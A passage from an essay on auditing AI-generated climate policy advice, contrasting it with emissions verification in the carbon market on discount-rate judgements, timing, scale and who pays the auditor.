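An audit can catch mistakes, but many of the most important disagreements about climate advice aren't about mistakes. Raising the discount rate from 1.4 to 1.9 per cent cuts the present value of the same damage from $36 to $25, or by about 30 per cent. An error of that size would be a scandal in the carbon market, but an auditor can't measure which discount rate is right. She can report that the briefing failed to disclose its rate or used a different one from the minister's, but if she declares a rate wrong, she is making policy. An audit opinion could even do harm if it made a political choice look like a measured fact.

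The timing also differs, because emissions verifiers review a year that has ended, while an audit of advice has to finish before the decision, when nobody knows the outcome. Emissions verifiers also see thousands of installations, many of them similar and all reporting every year, so they learn what a suspicious report looks like. There are far fewer national carbon-price decisions, and no agreed monitoring method to check them against. If a government created accredited auditors for AI advice now, they would have to start by checking the advice against documents and sources, because those already exist.

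In the carbon market, operators choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to keep their clients happy. Accreditation exists partly to counteract this. A ministry that chose and paid the auditor of its own advice would create the same problem. A national audit office would be a better choice where it has the expertise, because it already reports to parliament rather than to the minister.
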